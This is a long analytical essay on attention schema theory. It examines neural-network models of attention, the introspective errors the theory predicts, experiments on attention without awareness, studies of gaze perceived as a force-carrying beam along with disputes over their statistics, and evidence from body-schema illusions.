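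| Farrell and colleagues | A similar network for images | Training to predict the network's own attention |
| Saxena and colleagues | A codebook of attention patterns | Training to rebuild the scores |

Only Piefke and colleagues let the agent decide whether to track its attention at all. Even they gave it a square that matched its attention window in size, starting position and possible moves. They acknowledge this and plan to give later agents a resource without any such structure.

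Their criterion for a schema is also weak. They count the square as one if it "contains information about the attentional state", but so does almost anything that varies with attention. A decoder could find the window 60% of the time from the screen alone, nearly as often as from the square, yet a noisy picture is not a model of attention. Better evidence is that the agent controlled the square and lost reward when the square moved at random. This partly meets Thobani's requirement that an agent use a model's predictions to guide its actions. But it shows only that the agent depended on the square, which may have worked as a simple reminder without predicting anything.

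The simplicity of the ball game also limits the kinds of inaccuracy it can reveal. The attention window never changes size, fades at the edges or splits in two, although Wilterson and Graziano point out that human attention varies in all these ways. A model can put the window in the wrong place, but the game gives it almost no way to misrepresent what kind of thing the window is. The game can therefore suggest how precisely a system needs to track where its attention is, but it has little bearing on why people describe awareness as intangible.

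None of these networks reports on its attention in words. According to *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026), showing why a model of attention helps control does not yet explain why the same model should account for what people say about awareness. Piefke and colleagues tentatively connect the two, suggesting that if the schema contains only partial information about attention, people may be aware of only that part.

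Wilterson and Graziano imagine putting their agent's information about attention into words. The description would mention something, besides the ball and the paddle, that moves and can be directed, and without which the ball effectively disappears from view. They think this resembles the way people describe consciousness. But they wrote the description themselves, based on what they presumed the agent had learned. The agent could not produce words, so the experiment could not show whether its own report would have been exact, simplified or wrong.

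## Which inaccuracies does the theory predict, and why those?

None of these networks could talk, so we have to use thought experiments to consider what a talking one would report. In *Consciousness Engineered*, Graziano (2016) imagines a robot looking at an apple. The robot has models of the apple, itself and its own attention, and a program searches these models to answer questions.

Graziano asks the robot about its mental relationship to the apple, and the robot says that it has "a mental possession of the apple". He then asks what physical properties this possession has. The robot knows what physical properties are, because its models of its body and the apple contain some, but it finds none for the possession. It concludes that the possession is an essence inside it, a non-physical part of itself.

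This answer is inaccurate in two ways. It omits the competing signals that make up the robot's attention, and it misdescribes attention, a physical process, as a non-physical possession. The robot would make a tracking error if it claimed to possess the apple while its attention was on something else.

| Inaccuracy | What a person's report might be like | Why the theory expects it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
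| Omission | It doesn't mention neurons or competing signals | Those details would not help to control attention | Always |
| Misdescription | "Something non-physical in me takes hold of the apple" | The schema depicts what attention does, but not how | Always |
| Tracking error | "I saw nothing", although a faint shape drew the person's attention | A weak signal fails to update the schema | Occasionally |

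Omission and misdescription come from the way the schema is built, so everyone should show them all the time, whereas tracking errors depend on the circumstances.

### Omission

Graziano (2019), in *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*, works out what the schema omits by starting with a textbook description of attention and deleting whatever the brain has no use for. He deletes neurons, synapses, inhibition, pathways and brain regions, as well as technical distinctions such as the one between attention captured by an outside event and attention that a person directs.

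That last deletion is hard to justify, because a controller that has to counteract distractions needs to detect them. Graziano restored this distinction a year later, when he listed what the schema describes. In 2016 he had also cited a study by Pesquita, Chapman and Enns, which suggested that people can tell whether something drew another person's attention or the person chose to direct it. People also make this distinction in everyday speech, as when they say that something caught their eye.

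The theory therefore clearly predicts that reports will omit the physical machinery of attention, but it is less clear about which features of attention's behaviour they will omit. The prediction about machinery is less informative, because almost any theory of introspection would predict that people are unaware of their own synapses.

### Misdescription

After the deletions, Graziano is left with a vague "thing" inside a person that can grasp an apple or the thought that 2 + 2 = 4. When this "thing" grasps an object or idea, the person understands it, finds it vivid, can choose to react to it and can remember it later.

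The attention schema's description of attention is mostly right in outline, since attended things do have more influence on decisions and memory, and attention does happen inside the head. Its mistake is to depict something that affects decisions, memory and behaviour without any physical workings that could produce those effects. Graziano and Webb call this "physically incoherent".

Leaving out the mechanism is not enough to produce this description. In *What makes us so certain that we're conscious?* (2020), Graziano imagines connecting a perfect speech engine to several machines. One has only a model of where its attention is pointing. It would say things like "Over here! Over there!" and never mention consciousness, even though its model leaves out the mechanism as completely as a person's does. The black square in the ball game, which marked only the position of the window, is a model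 of this kind. Another machine represents its attention as a moray eel darting around the world, and it would claim that there was an eel. Another has no attention, but its model of itself includes a powerful non-physical essence, and it would claim to be conscious.

The theory has to explain what the schema includes as well as what it leaves out. The argument from control explains some of what it includes. A schema that predicts the effects of attention has to represent that attended things influence memory and action, and whose memory and action they influence, which ties the process to the person. But the argument gives no reason to represent attention as non-physical.

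Graziano expects the misdescription to persist even in people who know it is wrong. He imagines a girl pretending to be a puppy. She says she is one, but her body schema, the sight of her hands and her memory of eating breakfast with a spoon all contradict the claim. If someone could rewrite all of this information, she would sincerely believe she was a puppy. Pointing out that puppies don't understand English might give her a reason to doubt the belief, but she would still feel like a puppy. Similarly, awareness can still seem like an ethereal essence to a person who accepts attention schema theory.

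This makes the prediction hard to test by asking people for their opinions. *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 2018), which discusses why people think consciousness is hard to explain, cites a survey of professional philosophers in which 56% endorsed physicalism about the mind, the view that the mind is wholly physical, and 27% rejected it. But these were considered judgements, and some of the physicalists may have overruled a contrary intuition. Chalmers also says it is hard to know how widely people in general share such intuitions.

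### What the schema should get right

The schema should usually be right about what a person is attending to, because otherwise it couldn't help control attention. If Bob says he was conscious of a highway sign, Graziano expects that he had at least some attention on it. If Bob says he wasn't, he almost certainly had none. Graziano, who has studied both the body schema and attention, remarked in 2019 that separating awareness from attention seemed harder than separating the arm schema from the arm.

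Graziano and Webb expect tracking errors mainly when a stimulus is barely detectable because it is very dim or another image masks it, much as the body schema loses track of a numb arm. They regard occasional errors like these as normal.

Chalmers doubts that the model tracks attention. Awareness seems to him to cover everything a person perceives, attended to or not, which would explain why the idea of unconscious perception surprises people at first. He would call the model one of perception, or of mental representation in general. If he is right, people should report awareness of things that their brains have processed but that they haven't attended to.

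Graziano replies that reports of awareness follow attention and not everything the brain represents, just as the arm schema, a model of the arm, follows the arm and not moving objects in general. He thinks people who claim to be aware of things outside their attention are using "attention" in its everyday sense of a single narrow focus. In the scientific sense, they are probably attending to all of these things to some degree.

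This is a fair answer as long as experimenters can measure attention without relying on what people say they are aware of. Otherwise, a defender of the theory could explain away any conflicting report by supposing that the person had attended a little.

### Attention without awareness, and the reverse

Graziano and Webb set out five possible relationships between attention and awareness. Each has different implications for whether one can occur without the other.

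| Relationship | Attention without awareness | Awareness without attention |
|---|---|---|
| They are the same thing | Impossible | Impossible |
| Awareness has to come first | Impossible | Possible |
| Attention has to come first | Possible | Impossible |
| They are independent | Possible | Possible |
| Awareness is the brain's model of attention | Expected, mainly for weak stimuli | Unlikely, but not excluded |

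Attention schema theory predicts almost the same asymmetry as the view that attention has to come first, so finding the asymmetry would not show which view is right. The theory also predicts that people control their attention less well when they are unaware of what has drawn it, and experimenters have tried to test this prediction.

Attention without awareness needs only a schema that fails to update. For awareness without attention, the brain would have to attach the schema to the wrong thing. Suppose a person is attending to a plate, and the brain mistakenly links the schema to its representation of a nearby apple. The brain would then contain all the information behind the claim "I am aware of the apple". Graziano and Webb accept that this could happen, but they give two reasons to think it unlikely. First, some psychologists have proposed that attention may be necessary to bind the parts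 of a representation together. Without attention on the apple, the brain might be unable to link the apple to the schema at all. Second, the brain represents unattended things weakly, so they have little influence on what a person says. Even if the error occurred, the person would probably not report being aware of the apple.

If binding requires attention, the error can't occur. If the signal is instead too weak to reach speech, the error might be common but rarely reported, and an experimenter who relies on reports would underestimate how often it occurs.

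The asymmetry also depends on how much evidence the schema requires before it registers attention. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that attention to a thing ranges from 0 to 1 and the schema's reading of it has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Amount of attention | Error | If the schema registers readings above 0.3 | If it registers readings above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
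| 0.8 (clear stimulus) | Attention without awareness | Practically never | Practically never |
| 0.25 (faint stimulus) | Attention without awareness | 69% | 7% |
| 0 (ignored) | Awareness without attention | 0.1% | 16% |

With the stricter threshold, the errors show the asymmetry that Graziano and Webb predict. With the more lenient one, the schema treats ignored things as attended more often than it misses faint ones. The brain plausibly has reason to be strict, because at any moment a person ignores far more things than they attend to. With a hundred ignored things in view, the lenient threshold would produce about 16 false readings at a time, and the strict one usually none. But a model of attention doesn't have to be strict, so having one doesn't by itself produce the asymmetry.

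### The comparison with colour

The visual system discards much of the information in an apple's light when it reduces that light to red. A spectrum has a value at every wavelength, but Chalmers notes that a system could encode colours with three numbers, for red versus green, blue versus yellow, and brightness.

Colour shows the same kinds of inaccuracy. Calling an apple red leaves out the wavelengths, which is an omission. It is also a misdescription, because red looks like a simple quality spread over the apple's skin, when the skin actually reflects some wavelengths more than others. Chalmers uses the philosopher Richard Hall's term "dummy properties" for such qualities. They let the visual system mark which objects are alike without representing the physics that makes them alike. The visual system also represents them separately from properties such as shape and position, so they seem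 impossible to reduce to anything physical.

Chalmers suggests that introspection could treat relations in the same way. A long chain of causes connects a person to the apple they see, and a model of the mind could replace the chain with one basic relation, "aware of". He thinks Graziano's theory can be adapted to say this, though Graziano doesn't put it in these terms. The model would then be inaccurate because it makes awareness seem simple when attention is complex.

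Graziano and Webb point out that a colour has a precise location, a definite brightness and often a sharp edge. Attention has none of these and is only vaguely inside the head, so a model of it should depict something much less tangible than a colour. This may help explain why awareness seems ghostly while red doesn't.

The other difference is more awkward for the theory. According to Chalmers, people accept fairly easily that objects don't really have the colours they seem to have, but find it much harder to accept that their experiences aren't what they seem. He calls this the "resistance problem" and credits the philosopher François Kammerer with raising it. Graziano's story about the puppy doesn't solve it, because people have no more control over the visual system's model of red than over the attention schema. The comparison with colour can explain why awareness would seem simple, but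 not why people are so reluctant to accept that it isn't as it seems.

### Leaving out the mechanism and denying it

The theory is weakest in explaining why a model that leaves out a mechanism would produce a report that there isn't one. A subway map leaves out streets without implying that they don't exist.

David Armstrong addressed a similar problem in *The headless woman illusion and the defence of materialism* (1968). Opponents of materialism, the view that the mind is physical, had argued that mental processes don't appear to be physical processes in the brain. Armstrong replied that we should expect this even if they are. He compared it to a stage trick in which a cloth hides a woman's head. As Chalmers explains it, the audience doesn't see that the woman has a head, and so sees her as having no head. Similarly, people don't detect by introspection that consciousness is a brain process,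 and so believe they have detected that it isn't one.

Chalmers objects that failing to perceive something doesn't usually make it seem absent. A person whose head is hidden behind someone in a crowd doesn't look headless. Chalmers may have no idea how the processes on his computer work, but they don't seem non-physical to him. His most troublesome example for the theory is belief. When people introspect on their belief that Paris is in France, they don't notice any neurons, yet the belief doesn't seem ethereal the way an experience does.

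The trick presumably works because the audience can't tell that anything is in the way. An attention schema might mislead people for the same reason, since introspection gives no sign that the schema has left anything out. This would explain why the hidden head in the crowd doesn't mislead anyone. But introspection also gives no sign that it leaves out the machinery behind beliefs, so this can't be the whole explanation.

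Kammerer raised a related objection to attention schema theory. If the schema merely lacks information about physical properties, people should think of consciousness as having a weight, size and hardness they don't yet know. Instead, they think of it as having no such properties.

Graziano argues that people regard weight and texture as irrelevant to consciousness, just as taste is irrelevant to touch. When someone taps you on the shoulder, your brain's model of the touch includes its location, pressure and duration, but nothing about taste. It doesn't need to record that taste is absent, and you don't think of the touch as bland or as having an unknown taste. He makes an exception for location, because he thinks the schema places attention roughly inside the body. Awareness would then seem like a ghost, which occupies a place but has no other physical properties.

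This is a good reply to Kammerer's version of the objection. It might also explain why people feel that awareness couldn't possibly be a pattern of neural activity, since the claim that a touch is really a flavour would sound just as absurd. But the reply has two problems. The first is that it applies equally to beliefs, which also lack weight and texture but don't seem ghostly.

The second problem is that attention itself has no weight or texture. By "non-physical" Graziano means that a person can't push on an experience, scratch it or put it on a scale. The same is true of any process, including entirely physical ones such as a football match. If people say only that their awareness is somewhere inside them and has no weight, they are describing attention correctly. They are mistaken only if they say that nothing physical carries it out, and the comparison with taste doesn't explain why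 they would say that.

Graziano's papers also differ on where the mistake happens. In his reply to Kammerer, he says the schema contains nothing about physical substance, so the mistake arises later, when higher cognition uses the schema. But in the same paper he says that the brain's deeper models incorrectly inform people that they have an ethereal essence, and in 2020 he wrote that the model of attention "tells us that we have a kind of magical or nonphysical power". If the schema itself depicts attention as non-physical, the theory doesn't need to explain how leaving out physical substance leads people to deny it, but it is hard to see why a model that evolved to control attention would include this. If the schema leaves out physical substance, its content is easier to explain, but the theory must also explain how higher cognition goes wrong.

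Dolega and Dewhurst (2020), in *Fame in the Predictive Brain*, explain the inaccuracies differently, based on their argument that predictive processing requires a frugal schema. Rorot reports that the schema's sparseness makes experience seem special, irreducible and "nonfunctional".

Frugality is a good reason for a model to be sparse, but it doesn't explain why this sparse model makes experience seem special. In predictive processing, the brain's models of hands and apples have to be frugal too, yet neither seems irreducible. Also, if "nonfunctional" means that experience appears to do nothing, it conflicts with Graziano's account, in which awareness seems to give people the power to react.

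Frugality explains more when combined with Chalmers's idea about relations. A single basic relation requires less information than a chain of causes, so there is reason to expect a frugal model to use one. The example of colour suggests that people who rely on such a simple code will take what it represents to be simple. So the prediction that awareness will seem simple is fairly secure. The prediction that it will seem immaterial is less secure, and the theory still has to explain why people make this mistake about awareness but not about beliefs.

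### "Caricature" and "illusion"

Illusionism is the philosophical view that consciousness isn't what it seems, and that the task is to explain why it seems that way. In 2016 Graziano said that his theory belonged in this category, and that he disliked the name but not the ideas behind it. Most people take an illusion to be something that doesn't exist, but attention does exist. The word also suggests that the brain has made an error, when it is only leaving out unnecessary detail, as a good model does. And an illusion seems to need someone to experience it, which makes the explanation sound circular. He prefers to call consciousness a "caricature" of attention.

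Graziano reserves "illusion" for a mistake in a model that can lead to errors in behaviour. By this standard, the attention schema's omissions and misdescriptions are caricature, because they are present even when the schema is working well. A tracking error is closer to an illusion, because it can make attention harder to control.

By 2024 Graziano was calling his theory illusionist, though he still thought "caricature" might be the better word. He compared an introspective report to a photograph of a house that has been photocopied too many times. The copy shows a flat, three-inch house with smudgy edges, which doesn't exist, but the camera did photograph a real house. He contrasted this view with hard illusionism, on which the brain's model of consciousness doesn't correspond to anything real and might be learned from culture. He thought hard illusionism unlikely because brains that use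 energy to model nothing would be unlikely to evolve, and because people in almost all cultures seem to have a similar model.

Graziano argues that whatever the model represents must be able to affect neurons, should resemble people's descriptions of consciousness in outline, and should change when their reports of consciousness change. He proposes that the model represents attention, so he is committed to the view that reports of awareness are roughly right about what attention does and usually right about where it is directed. Hard illusionism gives no reason to expect reports to be accurate in either respect.

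## Do people make the predicted errors about attention?

Experimenters can measure a person's attention without asking what the person is aware of. People respond faster to things that appear where they are attending, so response times show where attention has gone. If an image speeds up responses at its location but the person reports not seeing it, the report leaves out a shift of attention.

Attention and awareness usually agree, as the theory expects. Graziano and Webb cite a film of people passing a basketball. Most viewers who concentrate on the ball fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit crossing the court.

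### Attention to things people don't see

Some of the earliest exceptions came from a patient with blindsight. Graziano and Webb report that Kentridge and colleagues got the patient to attend to places in the blind part of the visual field. This improved the patient's performance on visual tasks there, although the patient reported seeing nothing. One person with brain damage is limited evidence about everyone's attention, but other researchers have since found something similar in people with normal vision. An image can draw their attention even when it is too brief to see or when a second image masks it.

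In *Cortical networks involved in visual awareness independent of visual attention* (2016), a brain-imaging study from Graziano's laboratory, a stimulus drew a similar amount of attention whether or not people were aware of it. The theory treats the unaware cases as tracking errors, but it must then explain why the brain failed to register attention that was about as strong as usual. Graziano and Webb suggest that weak signals fail to update the schema, but this doesn't explain how a signal can be strong enough to draw attention and still too weak to update the schema.

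Some researchers report the opposite error, awareness without attention, but others reject their evidence. Attention without awareness is therefore much easier to demonstrate. The theory predicts roughly this asymmetry, but so does the view that attention has to come before awareness.

### Why control is the more informative test

Graziano and Webb predict that people control attention less well when they are unaware of what has drawn it. This prediction separates attention schema theory from views on which awareness merely follows attention or has nothing to do with it. On those views, attention should behave in much the same way without awareness. Losing awareness should make control worse only if awareness is part of the machinery that controls attention.

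Graziano and Webb rely on two earlier experiments. In 1997, McCormick briefly showed people a cue on one side of a screen, which meant the target would probably appear on the other side. A sudden cue draws attention to itself, so people had to pull their attention away from it to do well. They managed this when they saw the cue, but when they didn't, their attention stayed on the cue's side and they did worse.

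In 2006, Tsushima and colleagues asked people to identify letters in the middle of a screen while dots moved at the edge. The dots disrupted the task most when their motion was too faint to notice. Both results are surprising, because one would expect a visible stimulus to affect people more. Graziano and Webb attribute them to the brain's inability to correct for a shift of attention it hasn't registered. Their summaries of the two experiments omit sample sizes and effect sizes, so they show the direction of the results but not their strength.

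They also cite experiments in which subliminal words activated racial stereotypes. People who opposed racism showed biased judgements after words they hadn't noticed, but could hold back the bias when they were aware of what had prompted it. These experiments tested control over judgements, so they support the theory only indirectly.

Graziano and Webb anticipate the complaint that all of this is obvious, since nobody can control a reaction to something they don't know about. They answer that this intuition explains nothing, because it uses consciousness to explain conscious control. They are right, but a result that almost everyone expects is weak evidence for any particular theory.

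### Three experiments on seen and unseen cues

Webb, Kean and Graziano (2016), in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*, tested three predictions based on how an arm behaves when the brain lacks a good model of it. The arm wobbles, it is slow to leave an unwanted position, and outside forces move it more easily.

In the first experiment, 75 people looked at the centre of a screen while a white spot appeared for about 50 milliseconds on the left, on the right or not at all. A ring then appeared on each side and acted as a mask. If the rings followed the spot immediately, they usually hid it. If they came about 50 milliseconds later, people usually saw it. A slightly tilted line then appeared in one of the rings, and people pressed a key to show which way it leaned. The spot didn't predict the side. Webb and colleagues measured the attention it had drawn as

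Δt = (average response time when the line was on the other side) − (average response time when it was on the spot's side)

At the end of each trial, people reported whether they had seen a circle. They said yes on 80% of trials that gave them time to see the spot, 30% of trials meant to hide it, and 11% of trials without a spot.

Visible and hidden spots drew about the same amount of attention overall (p = 0.30 for the difference), but the timing differed. Webb and colleagues tested attention at five moments between 165 and 590 milliseconds after the spot appeared. Attention to visible spots stayed roughly constant, while attention to hidden ones rose and fell, and was higher than attention to visible ones at 270 milliseconds. The difference between the two patterns was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and also appeared when Webb and colleagues kept only the trials on which people's answers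 matched the intended condition.

Each person was tested at only one of the five moments, because testing one person at all five would have taken an estimated 7.5 hours. The "wobble" is therefore a difference between groups of 15 people, not a change observed in any one person's attention.

The second experiment, with 75 new people, omitted the question about the circle, which made the spot irrelevant. When something irrelevant draws attention, attention normally leaves it and then briefly avoids its location, which psychologists call inhibition of return. This happened with the visible spots, where attention fell below zero at 485 milliseconds. With the hidden spots, attention fell to zero but not below it.

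Together, the two experiments come closest to testing control. When the spot was visible, people held their attention on it if they had to report it and suppressed that attention if they didn't. When it was hidden, the two patterns didn't differ significantly at any moment. The same pattern of attention to hidden spots therefore counts as instability in the first experiment but as a failure to suppress in the second. In the second, attention also left the hidden spot without any active suppression, whereas the comparison with the arm would suggest that it should get stuck there.

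In the third experiment, which used no masks, 26 people looked for a single dark pixel. Webb and colleagues adjusted the pixel for each person so that it was sometimes visible and sometimes not. It came in a stronger and a weaker version, and the difference in strength affected attention more when people were sure they hadn't seen the pixel than when they were sure they had (p = 0.03). This fits the prediction that outside influences affect attention more without awareness.

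### Other explanations for the loss of control

The hidden spots may simply have been weak, and people may have been cautious about claiming to see them. Signal detection theory separates how well people detect something from how readily they say yes:

d′ = z(share of "yes" answers when it was there) − z(share of "yes" answers when it wasn't)

Here z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left. A d′ of zero means people can't detect the thing at all. From the averages in the first experiment, d′ is about 0.7 for the spots meant to be hidden and about 2.1 for the visible ones. So the hidden spots left some trace that people could use, and a cautious person might still have answered "no". Caution could produce similar results in blindsight.

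Weak signals can also explain why unseen things sometimes have more effect than seen ones. Suppose the brain suppresses a distractor only when its signal is above 3, and that suppression reduces its effect by 4. Faint motion of strength 2 then distracts by 2, while obvious motion of strength 5 distracts by only 1. The brain can do this without a model of its attention. If people also report only strong signals, the distractors they fail to suppress will be the ones they say they can't see.

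Webb and colleagues reply that signal strength can't be the explanation, because hidden spots sometimes drew more attention than visible ones. This rules out the view that visible things always draw more attention, but not the view that holding or suppressing attention requires a strong signal. The third experiment is harder to explain by signal strength. If attention levels off once a signal is strong, the pixel's contrast would matter less when people saw it, but people should also have paid more attention overall to the pixels they saw. Webb and colleagues found no significant difference.

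Another explanation comes from global workspace theory, in which people become conscious of information when its signal is strong enough to reach systems all over the brain, including those for speech, memory and planning. Information about an unseen cue wouldn't reach the planning systems, so people couldn't use it to redirect their attention. Webb and colleagues consider a similar idea, that people who see a cue can decide what to do about it. They argue against this because inhibition of return is automatic and the effects in the third experiment arose within 50 milliseconds, too fast for a decision.

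The second argument is weaker than it looks. The target appeared 50 milliseconds after the pixel, but response times depend on everything that happens until the keypress, which took about 670 milliseconds on average in the first experiment. If 50 milliseconds is too short for a decision, it may also be too short for the brain to update a model of its attention and use that model to make a correction.

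Higher-order theories hold that people are conscious of something when the brain represents its own processing of that thing. They easily explain attention without awareness, since the brain can process a cue without representing that it is doing so. They predict that people control attention less well without awareness only if the brain also uses the higher-order representation to steer attention, which would make that representation much like an attention schema.

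| Finding | Weak signals and cautious reports | Global workspace | Attention schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen cues draw attention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People can't pull attention away from an unseen cue | Yes, if suppression needs a strong signal | Yes | Yes |
| Faint motion distracts more than obvious motion | Yes, if suppression needs a strong signal | Yes | Yes |
| Attention follows the task only when the cue is visible | Yes, if holding attention also needs a strong signal | Yes | Yes |
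| Inhibition of return is missing for hidden spots | Yes, if suppression needs a strong signal | Unclear, because it is automatic | Yes |
| Contrast matters more for unseen pixels | Only partly | Unclear | Yes |

Graziano and colleagues regard these theories as compatible. They argue that global workspace theory describes how the brain selects information, while attention schema theory explains why people claim to experience it. If so, both theories would predict worse control of attention to unseen things.

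The experiments couldn't separate the explanations because they all varied whether people were aware of the cue. People who see a cue have information about it and, according to attention schema theory, about their attention to it. In global workspace theory, information about the cue is enough to explain better control of attention, while attention schema theory's explanation depends on the information about attention. A stronger test would vary what people know about their own attention without changing how well they see the cue.

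### Do people treat gaze as a beam?

The theory also predicts that people misdescribe attention, and Graziano's laboratory has looked for such errors mainly in how people represent other people's attention. Some ancient Greek philosophers thought that vision works by something leaving the eyes, and belief in the "evil eye" exists in many cultures. Guterstam, Kean and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit model of other people's visual attention as an invisible, force-carrying beam*, tested whether people who reject such ideas still act as though they were true.

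In their first experiment, run online, Guterstam and colleagues showed people a paper tube standing on a table, with a man's face in profile on one side. People tilted a line on the screen to the angle at which they thought the tube would fall. If they treated the man's gaze as a gentle push, they should think the tube could lean further towards him, because the push would hold it up, and that it would fall sooner if it leaned away from him. The researchers calculated the angle towards him minus the angle away from him.

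Among the 147 people in the analysis, the difference was 0.64 degrees, compared with an average tilt of 17.7 degrees. Guterstam and colleagues calculate that a real beam would need a force of about a hundredth of a newton, like that of a light puff of air, to have this effect. When the man wore a blindfold, the difference was 0.15 degrees, which wasn't significantly different from zero.

They then repeated the experiment in the laboratory with variations. In one, the man faced away from the tube. In another, they showed the same picture but told some participants that he was looking past the tube at the wall. In a third, they told people that the tubes were made of concrete and weighed more than ten pounds, which should make a slight push irrelevant. The bias wasn't significantly different from zero in any of these variations. Eye tracking showed that people looked at the area around the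 tube about 99% of the time whichever way the man faced, so staring at him doesn't explain the results.

None of the online participants guessed what the experiment was about. Guterstam and colleagues asked 724 people how vision works, and 34 of the 656 who gave clear answers (about 5%) said that something leaves the eyes. The bias remained when the researchers excluded participants who believed this.

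### The argument over the statistics

The main criticism was that Guterstam and colleagues never tested whether the bias differed between their conditions. They found a significant bias when the man's eyes were open and no significant bias when he wore a blindfold, but didn't compare the two directly. The blogger Neuroskeptic pointed this out in *Do You Believe in Eye-Beams?*, though he wasn't sure that it made much difference. He was also surprised that such a small effect appeared again in much smaller samples. Ricardo Vieira, a reader who wrote to the statistician Andrew Gelman about the study, thought the smaller samples were less of a concern, because the later experiments took place under controlled conditions and their margins of error were similar.

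Guterstam replied that each condition had its own hypothesis and its own test. He argued that a direct comparison could be significant even if the bias with open eyes wasn't, and that it would test the same data twice. Gelman (2019), in *The issue of how to report the statistics is one that we thought about deeply*, rejected this defence. He wrote that a hypothesis should be about the real effect, not whether a particular sample reaches significance. A nonsignificant bias of 0.15 degrees doesn't show that the true bias is zero.

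The published figures allow a rough version of the missing comparison. The last column below gives an estimated standard error for each difference, calculated by combining the standard errors of the two conditions as if the conditions were independent. A difference normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant.

| Comparison | People | Bias when the man looks at a paper tube | Bias in the other condition | Difference | Standard error |
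|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindfold (online) | 147 | 0.64° | 0.15° | 0.49° | 0.31° |
| Facing away | 25 | 0.67° | −0.26° | 0.93° | 0.38° |
| Blindfold (laboratory) | 15 | 0.63° | 0.18° | 0.45° | 0.35° |
| Looking at the wall | 15 and 15 | 0.63° | 0.12° | 0.51° | 0.49° |
| Concrete tubes | 25 and 17 | 0.67° | 0.11° | 0.56° | 0.35° |

Only the second difference is more than twice its standard error. But pooling the first three, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives an average difference of about 0.6 degrees with a standard error of 0.2. The same people took part in both conditions of those three comparisons, so the true uncertainty could be somewhat smaller or larger. Gelman's criticism of the method is right, but the main result probably still holds.

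The last two comparisons matter more for the theory, but they are too uncertain to rely on, because each difference is compatible with no effect. The wall condition is supposed to show that the bias depends on what the man is attending to, and the concrete condition is supposed to show that the bias works like a force.

Gelman also points out that the result is an average, so a few people with a strong bias could have produced it while everyone else had none. Vieira objected that the tube vanished as soon as people began to tilt the line, so the bias might have little to do with real objects. Guterstam and colleagues had removed the tube so that people couldn't just line up its corners. That was a sensible precaution, but it makes it harder to say how much the bias matters outside the task.

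### From a force to a movement

In a later study, *Implied motion as a possible mechanism for encoding other people's attention* (2020), Guterstam and Graziano reported that people respond to gaze as though it travelled through space. Another study from the same laboratory found that activity in brain areas that process visual motion carried information about which way a pictured person was looking.

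Görner, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2020), in *Does the brain encode the gaze of others as beams emitted by their eyes?*, proposed that the brain activity might reflect an expectation that the person is about to do something, such as reach for the object or walk towards it. This could also explain the results with the tubes. People often touch what they look at, a man in a blindfold is less likely to push a tube over, and a slight push wouldn't move a concrete one.

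In *Encoding gaze as implied motion*, Guterstam and Graziano replied that their pictures showed only a head, with no moving body, and that their behavioural results changed with what they told people the head was attending to. The second reply doesn't count against Görner and colleagues' explanation, because people tend to act on the things they attend to. Guterstam and Graziano accept that they can't rule that explanation out, and that they had shown only a correlation between gaze and a motion signal. They proposed testing whether adding streams of motion to a picture, too faint for people to notice, changed people's judgements of who was attending to what.

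The laboratory then ran an experiment of this kind and found that dots moving from a face towards an object influenced these judgements. The Psychologist, a British Psychological Society magazine, reported that the effect disappeared when the dots moved from the object to the face. This result is harder to explain by people expecting an action, since moving dots don't look like someone reaching or walking.

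Other experiments used the motion aftereffect, which makes still rocks seem to drift upwards briefly after someone watches a waterfall. *A motion aftereffect from viewing other people's gaze* found that people who had looked at a still picture of a face gazing at an object were more likely to judge that moving dots were going in the opposite direction to the gaze. The effect was absent when the face looked away from the object. In *Motion aftereffects from viewing another's gaze are restricted to the line of sight*, Renet, Löfström and colleagues (2026) found the aftereffect only on the line between the eyes and the object and just above it, and not when the person wore a blindfold. This fits an imagined beam from the eyes better than an imagined person walking, who would fill more of the scene. But Guterstam is a co-author, so this isn't an independent replication. These experiments also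 don't repeat the tube task, so they are better evidence that people treat gaze as moving than that they treat it as exerting force.

### What a beam has to do with awareness

If the results hold up, they help with a weak point in the theory, because a beam is a false addition to the model of attention rather than just an omission. Guterstam and colleagues suggest that the beam is a useful simplification because it links a person to an object they might act on.

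However, the beam is an odd match for the error that the theory most needs to explain. People describe their awareness as something that cannot be pushed or weighed, while the beam pushes on paper tubes. Graziano and colleagues try to connect the two by proposing that people automatically model a mind as a fluid or energy-like substance that has experiences, sits inside the body, can flow out of it and can affect the world. Scientists tested the last two properties and found them false, so most educated people no longer believe in them. No experiment could test the claim about experience in the same way, so it has survived.

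This is possible, but it creates a problem for the theory. If the automatic model depicts the mind as an energy that moves things, then the idea that awareness is completely non-physical comes partly from education, which removed the model's physical features. The experiments also tested how people represent someone else's gaze, which doesn't show that they represent their own attention in the same way.

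The beam also shows how far reports can differ from an implicit model. About 95% of those who gave clear answers to Guterstam and colleagues correctly said that light enters the eye, yet people's average judgements fitted the view that something leaves it. In the 1990s, Winer, Cottrell and colleagues found that more than half of American college students explicitly held that view. Guterstam and colleagues can't fully explain why the two sets of answers differ, but they suggest that the wording of the questions matters. People know that the Earth goes round the Sun but agree that the Sun seems to cross the sky, so a question about how vision seems may get a different answer from one about how it works. If so, a report about attention partly depends on which question the person thinks they are answering.

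The bias may also come from culture. People could pick up the association from stories about powerful eyes, and it could influence their judgements even if they would never endorse it, so leaving out the participants who openly believed in beams doesn't rule this out. Guterstam and colleagues instead think that such stories appeal to people because they fit a model that everyone's brain builds. The psychologist Jean Piaget found that most children think something comes out of the eyes, which suggests that the idea arises early, but children hear stories too. The online participants were in the United States and nearly all adults, so they probably knew about Superman's heat vision whether or not their brains model gaze as a beam.

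## How can a wrong report be evidence that an internal model exists?

Scientists are much surer that the brain models the body than that it models attention, and some of their best evidence for the body model, or body schema, comes from its mistakes. In the most striking case, the phantom limb, many people who have lost an arm still feel it and can say what position it seems to be in. Their reports can't come from the arm, so something in the nervous system must still represent one. Cut nerves in the stump may keep sending signals, but those signals produce the feeling of a hand only if the brain interprets them as coming from one.

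### Errors that revealed a model of the body

Psychologists can produce a milder error in people who have both arms. In the first rubber hand experiment, published in 1998, ten people rested their left arm behind a screen and looked at a rubber hand while the experimenters stroked both the rubber hand and the hidden hand with paintbrushes at the same time. People reported that they seemed to feel the brush they could see, and eight of the ten described the rubber hand as their own before anyone asked them about ownership.

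In a second experiment, people closed their eyes and slid their right index finger under the table until it seemed to line up with the left one. After the illusion, their judgements had shifted 23 millimetres towards the rubber hand. When the brushes were slightly out of time, the judgements shifted 13 millimetres away from it.

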